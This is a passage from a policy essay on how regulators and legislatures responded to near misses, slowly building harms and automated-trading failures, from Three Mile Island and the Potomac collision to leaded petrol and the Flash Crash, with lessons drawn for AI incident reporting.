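At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains how this fault led to a partial meltdown. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in its cooling system. The valve then stuck open, although control room instruments indicated that it had closed, and cooling water escaped as steam. The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core, so the operators relied on a reading from another part of the system. Because that reading wrongly suggested that there was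 plenty of water, they cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated and partly melted.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem of radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Later studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health, but nobody could be sure of that during the accident. The book *Three Mile Island* (2004) has a chapter for each day of the crisis. Thursday's title quotes an assurance that the danger was over for people off site, and Friday's is "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". That Friday, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area.

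Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if people had not made mistakes, and it traced those mistakes to poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. It also harshly criticized the NRC and recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five-member structure but replaced the chairman, and later gave the position more power. Members of the Kemeny Commission also considered recommending a halt to new reactors, but could not agree on one.

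The NRC stopped licensing new reactors while it decided what to change. It let one plant begin low-power tests in February 1980, and in August it issued its first full-power licence since the accident. In May 1980 it adopted an action plan that turned the findings of several investigations into a long list of tasks for itself and the industry. The resulting requirements covered equipment, control rooms, operator training and emergency drills. The agency also expanded an inspection programme that dated from 1977, so that at least two of its inspectors would work full-time at every plant.

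The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. It sends experienced staff from other plants to examine how a plant is run, then grades the plant. It cannot close a reactor and does not publish its grades, but company executives see how their plants compare with others. Because the institute is voluntary, it does not count as a protective response. Companies still had a strong reason to take it seriously, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

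Congress did much less. Birkland attributes this to polarised opinion and to the accident's "intangible effects". People can see dead birds on a beach after an oil spill, but they can't see a small dose of radiation. Each side could also claim the accident had proved it right. Opponents of nuclear power saw a near catastrophe, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had worked and nobody was hurt.

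In June 1980, Congress passed an NRC budget law that also tied reactor licences to emergency planning and raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. By a strict count, this was a protective statute passed 15 months after the Three Mile Island accident. But most of the new protection came from powers the NRC already had, and much of it lasted for decades before Congress and President Trump began to loosen reactor licensing.

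In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they noticed the open valve and stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, and recommended clearer instructions for operators. The company had not sent those instructions to Three Mile Island by the time the valve stuck there. The NRC had also looked into the Davis-Besse incident but did not alert operators at other plants.

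The fault and the operators' mistake were so similar in these two events that comparing them is close to a natural experiment on the effect of public knowledge. But unlike the other event, Three Mile Island also destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, so the industry faced a large financial loss as well as a frightened public.

### How people judge a near miss

The engineer's warning may have failed partly because people tend to treat a near miss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a mission that succeeded, failed, or was saved from failure by luck, and then rated the manager. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently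 from the one whose mission failed.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. All participants saw the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to take the risk. They felt less threatened by the same probability of failure, without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

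It is not always a mistake to find a near miss reassuring. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a type of close encounter has either a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster, and that both possibilities seem equally likely. After ten encounters without a disaster, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50 percent to about 28 percent:

*0.9^10 ÷ (0.9^10 + 0.99^10) ≈ 0.28*

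But the danger also depends on how often the encounters happen:

*expected disasters per year = close encounters per year × chance that each ends in disaster*

Someone who assumed these encounters almost never happen and then learns of ten in one year should probably become more worried, even though all ten ended well. A regulator that hears about near misses one at a time can easily overlook this.

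The way people describe a near miss also changes its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and offshore oil drilling. Participants underestimated the danger and took more risks when they saw a past event as a disaster that did not happen, but they were more willing to take precautions when the description made it clear that a disaster had almost happened. The pattern held for people with different levels of experience with the hazards.

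These experiments tested personal and managerial choices in hypothetical situations, so we can't use them to predict how a legislature would vote. They do suggest that the first widely accepted account of a near miss matters, perhaps more than it does after a disaster. After a near miss, unlike after an accident that kills 50 people, a company can plausibly say that its safeguards worked, and it may be right.

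### A hill in Virginia

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a hill in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had thought a controller's clearance allowed them to descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same hill. They reported it through a programme United had recently set up, and the airline warned its own pilots. No system existed for passing the warning to TWA.

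The FAA responded to the deaths before the end of the month by ordering airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1975 it started a programme that encouraged people to report near misses by promising not to punish most unintentional violations. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA agreed to collect the reports and remove the names. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and still works this way.

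People often cite aviation as an industry that learns from near misses, and this system is one of the main reasons. But the system was created only after a crash killed 92 people and it emerged that someone had already received a warning, not in response to the near miss itself.

The history of collision-avoidance equipment is similar. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot issue rules. Its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) recounts that between 1967 and 1987 the board made 116 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about preventing midair collisions. Eleven called for onboard equipment that would warn pilots and guide them away from other aircraft. The FAA required such equipment on large airliners in January 1989, after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

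### The Potomac collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. This time, there were ample data on close encounters before the accident. Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 encounters, about 13 a day, in which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

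The figure overstates the number of near misses, because many of these aircraft were passing each other legally after a pilot had confirmed seeing the other one. But the total also includes 85 encounters, about two a month, that are much harder to dismiss because the NTSB found the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In April 2024, an airline pilot reported to the NASA system a helicopter roughly 300 feet below the plane and suggested better separation between the two kinds of traffic.

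The evidence was spread across several databases with different access rules. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all told investigators that their data had not shown a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. The Army had no near-miss reports from the area. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) adds that "close encounter" had no standard definition, and that early and later counts for the airport conflicted.

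One of the usual warning signs even looked better than average. Near the airport, collision-avoidance equipment had issued 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment doesn't issue these instructions to a descending airliner below 900 feet, so that false alarms won't distract the crew, and the fatal collision happened at about 278 feet. The statistic therefore left out some of the most dangerous encounters.

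Missing information does not fully excuse the FAA. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations in the probable cause of the crash. A group working on helicopter traffic at the airport had proposed changes to the route involved, but the FAA had not adopted them.

Congress had also given up one possible protection. In 2012 it directed the FAA to begin writing a rule requiring many aircraft to carry receivers that show pilots the position of nearby traffic. The FAA had still not issued the rule in 2018, when Congress repealed the directive. In November 2024, less than three months before the crash, the agency told the NTSB that its existing requirements were adequate. The NTSB's simulations suggest that a receiver with spoken alerts would have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision, instead of about 20.

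After the crash, the FAA immediately restricted helicopters around the airport, and within seven weeks it removed the relevant part of the route from its charts. It also acted on a near miss in May 2025, suspending military training flights in the area after an Army helicopter caused airliners to abort their landings, according to AVweb's *Army Looks to Resume Helicopter Training Near Reagan National*. Nobody was hurt, but 67 people had died in the crash only a few months earlier, so it would have been very hard to describe the incident as a success.

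Congress has been slower. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025 that would require the receivers. Early in 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed to pass the House under a fast-track procedure. The House then passed its own bill. On November 17, 2026, committee leaders from both chambers agreed in principle to require the receivers on civilian aircraft, but AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reports that they had not settled the rules for military aircraft.

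In early December 2026, 22 months after the crash, Congress had still not enacted a statute, and both bills would lapse if it did not finish by the end of the year. The Senate's version would give operators until the end of 2031 to install the equipment, according to a Reuters story in French on Boursorama, *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères dans la région de Washington*. If that deadline stays in the final law, full protection will come nearly seven years after the collision.

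### The Cuban missile crisis

In the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known near miss, the people who had to respond afterward had also been in charge during the crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television, and for several days much of the world expected a nuclear war. Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, but war was avoided, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

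During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline", which opened at the end of August. Also in August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty took effect in October 1963, a year after the crisis, which was faster than most of the statutes that followed deadly disasters.

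The crisis only partly explains these agreements. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and people in and out of government had already suggested a direct line between the two capitals. Public fear of radioactive fallout had also been building for years. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were ready and the crisis supplied the political will. The test ban treaty was narrower than its supporters had hoped. It left underground testing legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and both continued testing for decades.

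The Cuban Missile Crisis is a poor guide to how governments respond to most near misses. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew first-hand how close they had come to nuclear war, whereas a legislator reading about an accident at a chemical plant has no comparable experience.

The Cuban missile crisis may have been at its most dangerous on October 27, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, or that, by some accounts, its captain wanted to fire it until another officer talked him out of it. The incident contributed nothing to either agreement, and it became widely known in the West only in 2002.

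### Whether near misses lead to agency rules

The cases above only partly fit the generalisation that near misses reliably lead to agency rules wherever a regulator collects and investigates them, and only rarely to statutes. The same is true of another case, from aviation. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and pulled up at the last moment.

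| Event | Who knew at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United flight near Dulles, 1974 | The airline | A warning to United's own pilots |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | The plant, the manufacturer and the NRC | No warning to operators at other plants |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The public | Licensing pause, new NRC requirements and a modest statute |
| San Francisco taxiway, 2017 | The public | New FAA procedures at the airport, and later part of a statute |
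| Close encounters near Reagan National, 2021–2024 | Pilots, controllers and the FAA, each in part | No change to the helicopter route |
| Aborted landings near Reagan National, May 2025 | The public | FAA suspension of Army training flights |

In all three public cases, an established regulator acted using powers it already had. The regulator did not act in the two cases where it held information that the public had not noticed. Collecting reports of near misses is therefore not enough. Someone must also be responsible for reviewing them as a whole and expect consequences for ignoring them. This evidence suggests that an AI accident is more likely to prompt regulatory action if outsiders hear about it within days, as they did with the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, than if it stays in a developer's files, provided that a regulator with the necessary powers exists.

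These cases probably make insider reporting look worse than it is. The near misses at Davis-Besse, at the Virginia hill and over the Potomac are well known because a disaster followed each of them. When a pilot's report leads an airport to repaint a confusing sign and no crash follows, hardly anyone writes about it. The NASA system regularly sends safety alerts to the authorities, but there is no good count of the accidents these have prevented. Lists of famous disasters usually make governments look more responsive than they are, but these cases have the opposite bias.

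Statutes after such incidents are less rare than the generalisation suggests. After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB could not hear what the pilots had said because the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had recorded over the conversation. In 2018 the board recommended recorders that keep 25 hours. After several near collisions on American runways in early 2023, investigators again found that recordings had been overwritten. Congress required the longer recordings in May 2024, although nobody had died in any of these incidents.

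Congress did so in a law that renewed the FAA's authority and funding, just as it had put the 1980 emergency-planning requirement into a law authorising the NRC's budget. Neither proposal had to pass as a separate bill, so its supporters did not need the kind of public anger that got the Oil Pollution Act passed. When Congress regularly renews an agency's funding or authority, legislators have repeated chances to add a modest safety rule, but without such an agency they would have to create the opportunity themselves.

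In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) argues that incident reporting for AI should cover near misses, as American systems for nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology do. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer would have to write down why it believes the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

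This would help with one of the problems near Reagan National, where there was no agreed definition of a close encounter. Ortega would also let the government agency investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. The NTSB can't require changes, which is one reason its recommendations about midair collisions could go unanswered for so long. But the FAA had the power to move a helicopter route and didn't use it until after the crash.

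## Harms that build up slowly without a single event

Unlike near misses, slow harms don't happen at a particular time and place. Leaded petrol, tobacco and asbestos harmed millions of people over decades, mostly without an accident for reporters to cover. In each case, governments took more than thirty years after the first credible warning to impose even limited controls. Damage to the ozone layer was also gradual, but governments imposed the first controls within four years.

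### Why slow harm rarely opens a policy window

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a "creeping crisis" as a threat that develops gradually and is foreshadowed by smaller events, but receives only intermittent attention and too little action from the authorities. Its examples include antibiotic resistance, climate change and the early years of AIDS. Because the definition requires an inadequate response, a list of creeping crises leaves out threats that governments dealt with early, and makes governments look worse than they are.

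A policy window opens only when a problem becomes urgent, which may never happen in a creeping crisis. Boin and colleagues give several reasons why governments let such problems grow. Officials often treat a symptom, and then attention fades while the cause remains. A politician who declares a crisis late risks being asked why nobody acted earlier. People may also depend on whatever causes the harm, such as cheap antibiotics or cars, and prefer to live with the danger.

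American politicians said little about AIDS for years. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. His death added almost nothing to what doctors knew, but it linked the disease to someone the public recognised.

### How long the first controls took

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) gives dates for the first warnings about a range of hazards and describes how governments responded. Most of the dates in the table come from that report and its second volume. The dates for strong evidence are judgement calls.

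| Harm | First credible warning | Strong independent evidence | First binding national control | Years from warning to control | Years from strong evidence to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922, a chemist's warning to US health officials | 1965, measurements of lead pollution | 1972, German limit on lead in petrol | 50 | 7 |
| Tobacco | 1931, tumours in rabbits from tobacco tar | 1950, British and American studies of lung cancer | 1965, US law requiring warnings on packets | 34 | 15 |
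| Asbestos | 1898, a British factory inspector's report | 1930, British study of asbestos workers | 1931, British rules on factory dust | 33 | 1 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, research on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1988, scientific review of ozone loss | 1978, US ban on most CFC aerosols | 4 | −10 (the control came first) |

Some of these controls were very weak. The American law on cigarette packets did not restrict who could smoke or where. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that the British dust rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and led to two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. A wider search might also find countries that acted earlier.

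Hindsight also makes the lags look longer. The agency studied hazards that turned out to be real, so its dates leave out the warnings that came to nothing, and a health official in 1922 could not have known which letters of warning would prove right.

Leaded petrol did have a sudden disaster in October 1924, when five workers who made the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after suffering hallucinations and paranoia. Another 35 became severely ill. New York banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on it, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

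The committee had seven months and examined 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926. The Public Health Service never did the studies, and Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, say the industry conducted and paid for all research on the additive for the next forty years.

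The deaths were a focusing event, but they drew attention to acute poisoning in factories, which the companies blamed on careless workers. A seven-month study was unlikely to detect slow harm to the public, and it may have made later action harder because the manufacturer could now cite an official clearance.

### Asbestos in the United States

In July 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule banning most products containing asbestos in stages. A federal appeals court in New Orleans overturned most of the ban in October 1991. The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give enough protection, and the court held that the agency had not shown milder rules would fail. Bans on new uses and a few existing products survived. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016.

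The EPA issued another ban in March 2024, 126 years after the British inspector's warning. It covers chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that companies still imported, and gives some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to stop using it. Companies and campaigners challenged the rule in the court that had overturned the first ban. In June 2025, under President Trump, the agency said it would reconsider the new ban, but it dropped that plan the following month.

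By then, American asbestos consumption had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year. Workplace limits, fear of the material and lawsuits all contributed. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. The American record on asbestos therefore looks much worse if we count only national bans than if we count how much asbestos people were still using.

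### What moved policy without a disaster

Lawsuits also exposed documents that companies had kept secret. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* draws on millions of pages that tobacco companies released because of American lawsuits, especially a 1998 settlement with 46 states. Notes from a 1988 meeting in London describe a plan to recruit scientists in many countries to "keep the controversy alive" over second-hand smoke. Industry lawyers chose which research to fund, partly to keep damaging results out of court.

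The strategy probably affected what the public believed. Of 180 North American newspaper articles on second-hand smoke research from 1981 to 1995, 66 percent gave the impression that scientists were still divided. The documents came out too late to explain the first controls on smoking. They may have helped with later ones, such as Ireland's 2004 ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces, but Bero does not test this.

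Better measurement mattered most for lead. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, had found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and in Mexican farmers who lived far from any factory, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that everyone in these comparisons had already absorbed lead from pollution. He had noticed the pollution while trying to keep lead out of the rock samples he used to date the Earth. He estimated that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

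AI could present the same difficulty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm from AI models after their release. This would help with harms that someone notices, but no parent could have reported that leaded petrol had lowered a child's IQ by a few points. Finding a harm like that requires comparing people exposed to the technology with people who are not, which gets harder as more people use it.

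A substitute can help, but leaded petrol had one from the start. Engineers knew in the early 1920s that alcohol also prevented engine knock. The situation changed in 1970, when General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, decided to fit catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits. Lead ruins the converters, so a powerful company now needed unleaded petrol. The EPA ordered a gradual reduction in the lead content of petrol in 1973, also citing the danger to health, and the rule survived the additive makers' lawsuits in 1976.

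Germany's limits on lead in petrol show how one large country can influence others. It set a limit of 0.4 grams a litre in 1972 and lowered it to 0.15 grams in 1976. A common European rule required unanimous agreement at the time, and an account in Needleman and Gee credits Germany's limits with getting other European countries to adopt stricter standards sooner. Down To Earth's *World freed from toxic leaded petrol* gives more credit to an American air-quality standard of 1978, although Germany had acted before then. Some countries took decades to follow either example. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* dates the first complete national ban to 1986, in Japan, and the last country, Algeria, stopped selling leaded petrol in 2021.

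Campaigners can sometimes create a focusing event for a harm that builds up slowly. In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who was dying of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working in an asbestos factory for only a few months. The government responded by carrying out recommendations that an official inquiry had made in 1979. A campaign against leaded petrol had a similar effect the following year. A royal commission recommended unleaded petrol in April 1983, with an election approaching, and the government accepted within half an hour.

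### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. It did so partly because cheap alternatives were available and many consumers had already stopped buying the sprays.

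CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and progress slowed. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. In May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. In September 1987, 28 months later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

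The ozone hole partly fits the definition of a focusing event. The ozone loss had built up over several years, but its discovery was sudden, and satellite images soon made it easy to picture. The hole's role in bringing about the treaty is easy to overstate.

However, other pressures were already pushing governments towards limits. The Vienna convention had already committed them to further talks when the finding was published. An American environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984, and a settlement gave the agency until 1987 to decide on further controls. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, backed international limits in 1986. Scientists also had not yet established what caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had set the Antarctic findings aside for this reason.

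Negotiators may have felt alarmed by the ozone hole even if they kept it out of their formal arguments, so Benedick's account doesn't settle whether it influenced them. The hole's effect is clearer after 1987. In March 1988 an international scientific review linked the ozone loss to CFCs, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The hole's discovery probably sped up the first treaty and did more to strengthen it later, but the American aerosol ban shows that controls could begin without that discovery.

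### The London smog

Londoners had complained about coal smoke since at least the seventeenth century, and several Victorian fogs had killed hundreds of people. Parliament had passed laws against smoke from factories but not from household fires. In December 1952, cold, still air trapped the smoke over the city for five days. Officials later estimated about 4,000 extra deaths, and more recent research suggests about 12,000.

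Even in this disaster, the scale became clear only when officials counted death certificates, because most of the victims were old or already ill and died of ordinary conditions such as bronchitis. The government at first blamed influenza for many of the later deaths. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, suggested privately that appointing a committee would at least make ministers look busy.

In 1954 the committee recommended controls on household smoke, and a backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, introduced his own bill, which he withdrew when the government promised to legislate. The Clean Air Act passed in July 1956, 43 months after the smog. This was slower than most statutes that followed sudden disasters, but very fast compared with the centuries of complaints before it. The Act let councils ban smoky fuel district by district, so protection arrived gradually, and another smog killed hundreds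 of Londoners in 1962. Many households were switching to gas and electricity anyway, which made the Act easier to accept.

### Children and social media

In November 2024 Australia passed a law requiring large social media platforms to keep out children under 16. It took effect in December 2025, and several other governments have announced similar plans. Pressure for the law built up without a single disaster, through parents' campaigns, individual suicides, a popular book on teenage mental health, and internal research that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

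Australia passed its social media law without waiting for strong evidence. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does to the average teenager. The law took seven years if we date the first credible warning to about 2017, when the argument that smartphones were damaging teenagers reached a wide audience. Governments took much longer to respond to lead, tobacco and asbestos.

The age of the people the law restricts may explain part of the difference. Britain restricted the sale of tobacco to children under 16 in 1908, decades before it did much about adult smoking. Legislators can restrict children without telling adult voters what to do, and parents are an unusually large and motivated group. In the United States, where children have free-speech rights, courts have blocked several state laws on minors' use of social media. Because these laws apply to children, they are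 weak evidence that governments would restrict an AI product that adults like and use at work.

### How much of the delay comes from scientific uncertainty

For the four harms in the table, the median time from the first warning to the first control was about 33 years, compared with 17 months from a sudden disaster to a statute. But the 17 months are counted from the disaster, and warnings usually came earlier. Congress held its first hearings on the oil spill bill 15 years before it passed the Oil Pollution Act. The NTSB began making recommendations about midair collisions 22 years before the FAA required warning equipment. If these cases are typical, hazards that cause sudden disasters also go uncontrolled for 15 or 20 years after the first warnings, and the lack of an event explains much less of the gap than it appears to from the raw figures.

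Scientific uncertainty may account for much of the rest. The median lag for the slow harms falls from about 33 years to four when it is counted from strong evidence instead of the first warning. Asbestos shows why the evidence can take so long. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and factories usually become less dusty in the meantime. A study of sick workers therefore describes conditions from decades ago, and the company can say that its factory is safe now. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Visitors to a factory also meet the healthy workers, since the others have left or died.

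Some of the uncertainty had causes other than the nature of the harm. Our World in Data attributes the early dismissal of worries about leaded petrol to a lack of empirical evidence, but that evidence was missing largely because hardly anyone outside the industry was looking for it. Tobacco companies paid to prolong doubt about the harms of smoking. A disaster that clearly harmed the public might have brought in independent investigators decades earlier, so the lack of one may explain some of the delay that seems to be due to scientific uncertainty.

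Governments have also delayed after scientists had largely agreed, which uncertainty can't explain. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace which estimated that a ban in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected there by 2030. Asbestos was cheap, its makers had formed cartels that held back substitutes, and the people it would kill did not yet know they were ill.

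## How regulators responded to failures of automated trading

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered, mostly within half an hour, with no news to explain it. The Flash Crash happened in markets where computer programs did much of the trading and reacted to one another faster than anyone could follow. It is one of the best historical cases of fast software failing in public. Some investors lost money, but nobody died.

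The regulators were also unusually well placed to respond. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, already had expert staff, trading records and the power to issue binding rules. The SEC approved the first safeguard within five weeks, but a database for tracking share trading across all exchanges took fourteen years. The CFTC's plan to regulate trading algorithms directly never took effect.

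### What happened on May 6

The official account comes from the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces its main steps. At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The sale would protect the company if the shares it owned lost value. The official report did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to CNN Money (2010).

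The company used a program that set its rate of selling by how much everyone had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price:

*contracts to sell this minute ≈ 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute*

This rule is sensible if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth because none wants to keep them. The rule then speeds up selling just as real buyers become scarce.

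At first, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts. These firms use computers to trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 busiest such accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. Other firms bought futures and immediately sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Just before 2:45:28, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped much further. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

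At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. E-mini prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

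### Disagreement over the cause

The official report treated the large sell order as the trigger. Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders had also started to behave differently. They compared each group's buying and selling with price changes second by second, using records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. The high-frequency traders' pattern was not significantly different from normal while prices were falling, but the pattern of the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, did change.

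This finding adds to the official account more than it contradicts it, and the official report used an early version of the analysis. It also suggests that a regulator looking for a malfunctioning program might not have found one among the fastest traders. They traded much as usual, but the selling far exceeded what they were willing to absorb. The records cover only completed trades, so they would not show whether these traders had withdrawn offers to buy.

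Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence for a different mechanism. Traders normally keep the prices of futures and shares in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If this trading broke down, the large seller could sell only to buyers in its own market.

In April 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the flash crash by "spoofing", which meant misleading other traders with large orders he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubt that he caused the crash and support the official account. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the cause is still not understood.

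Regulators acted before there was agreement on what caused the crash. They published preliminary findings 12 days after it, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and the SEC approved its first new rule, a trading pause, almost four months before the full report. A pause was a reasonable first rule because it gives buyers time to return, no matter what started the fall.

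### How long each response took

For each rule, the table shows how many months passed between the event and the rule's adoption, and between the event and the date its main requirements took effect. It also includes the trading halts introduced after the 1987 stock market crash and the systems rule that followed a software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

| Event | Response | What it does | Months to adoption | Months to taking effect |
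|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | Market-wide halts | Stop all share trading after a very large fall | 12 | 12 |
| Flash Crash | Single-stock pauses | Stop trading in one share after a sudden move | 1 | 1 |
| Flash Crash | Market access rule | Makes brokers block dangerous orders | 6 | 14 |
| Flash Crash | Limit up-limit down | Prevents trades outside a moving price band | 25 | 35 |
| Flash Crash | Consolidated audit trail | Records orders and trades across US share and options markets | 26 | 170 |
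| Flash Crash | German high-frequency trading law | Licenses firms and controls their algorithms | 36 | 36 |
| Flash Crash | European Union directive | Requires testing and controls for algorithms | 48 | 92 |
| Flash Crash | CFTC algorithm proposal | Would have required registration, testing and access to code | Withdrawn after 122 | Never |
| Knight Capital | Systems rule | Makes exchanges test and back up their systems | 28 | 39 |

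Not all of these rules exist because of the event beside them. The SEC had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, almost four months before the Flash Crash. Some brokers had been letting customers' orders go straight to an exchange unchecked. The rule requires brokers to automatically block orders that look like mistakes or exceed a customer's credit limit. As with the drug and oil laws, having a proposal ready probably saved a lot of time.

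### Trading halts and the test of August 2015

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 23 percent. A presidential task force partly blamed "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which investors used a formula to sell futures as prices fell. The task force recommended coordinated trading halts, and the exchanges introduced them a year after the crash.

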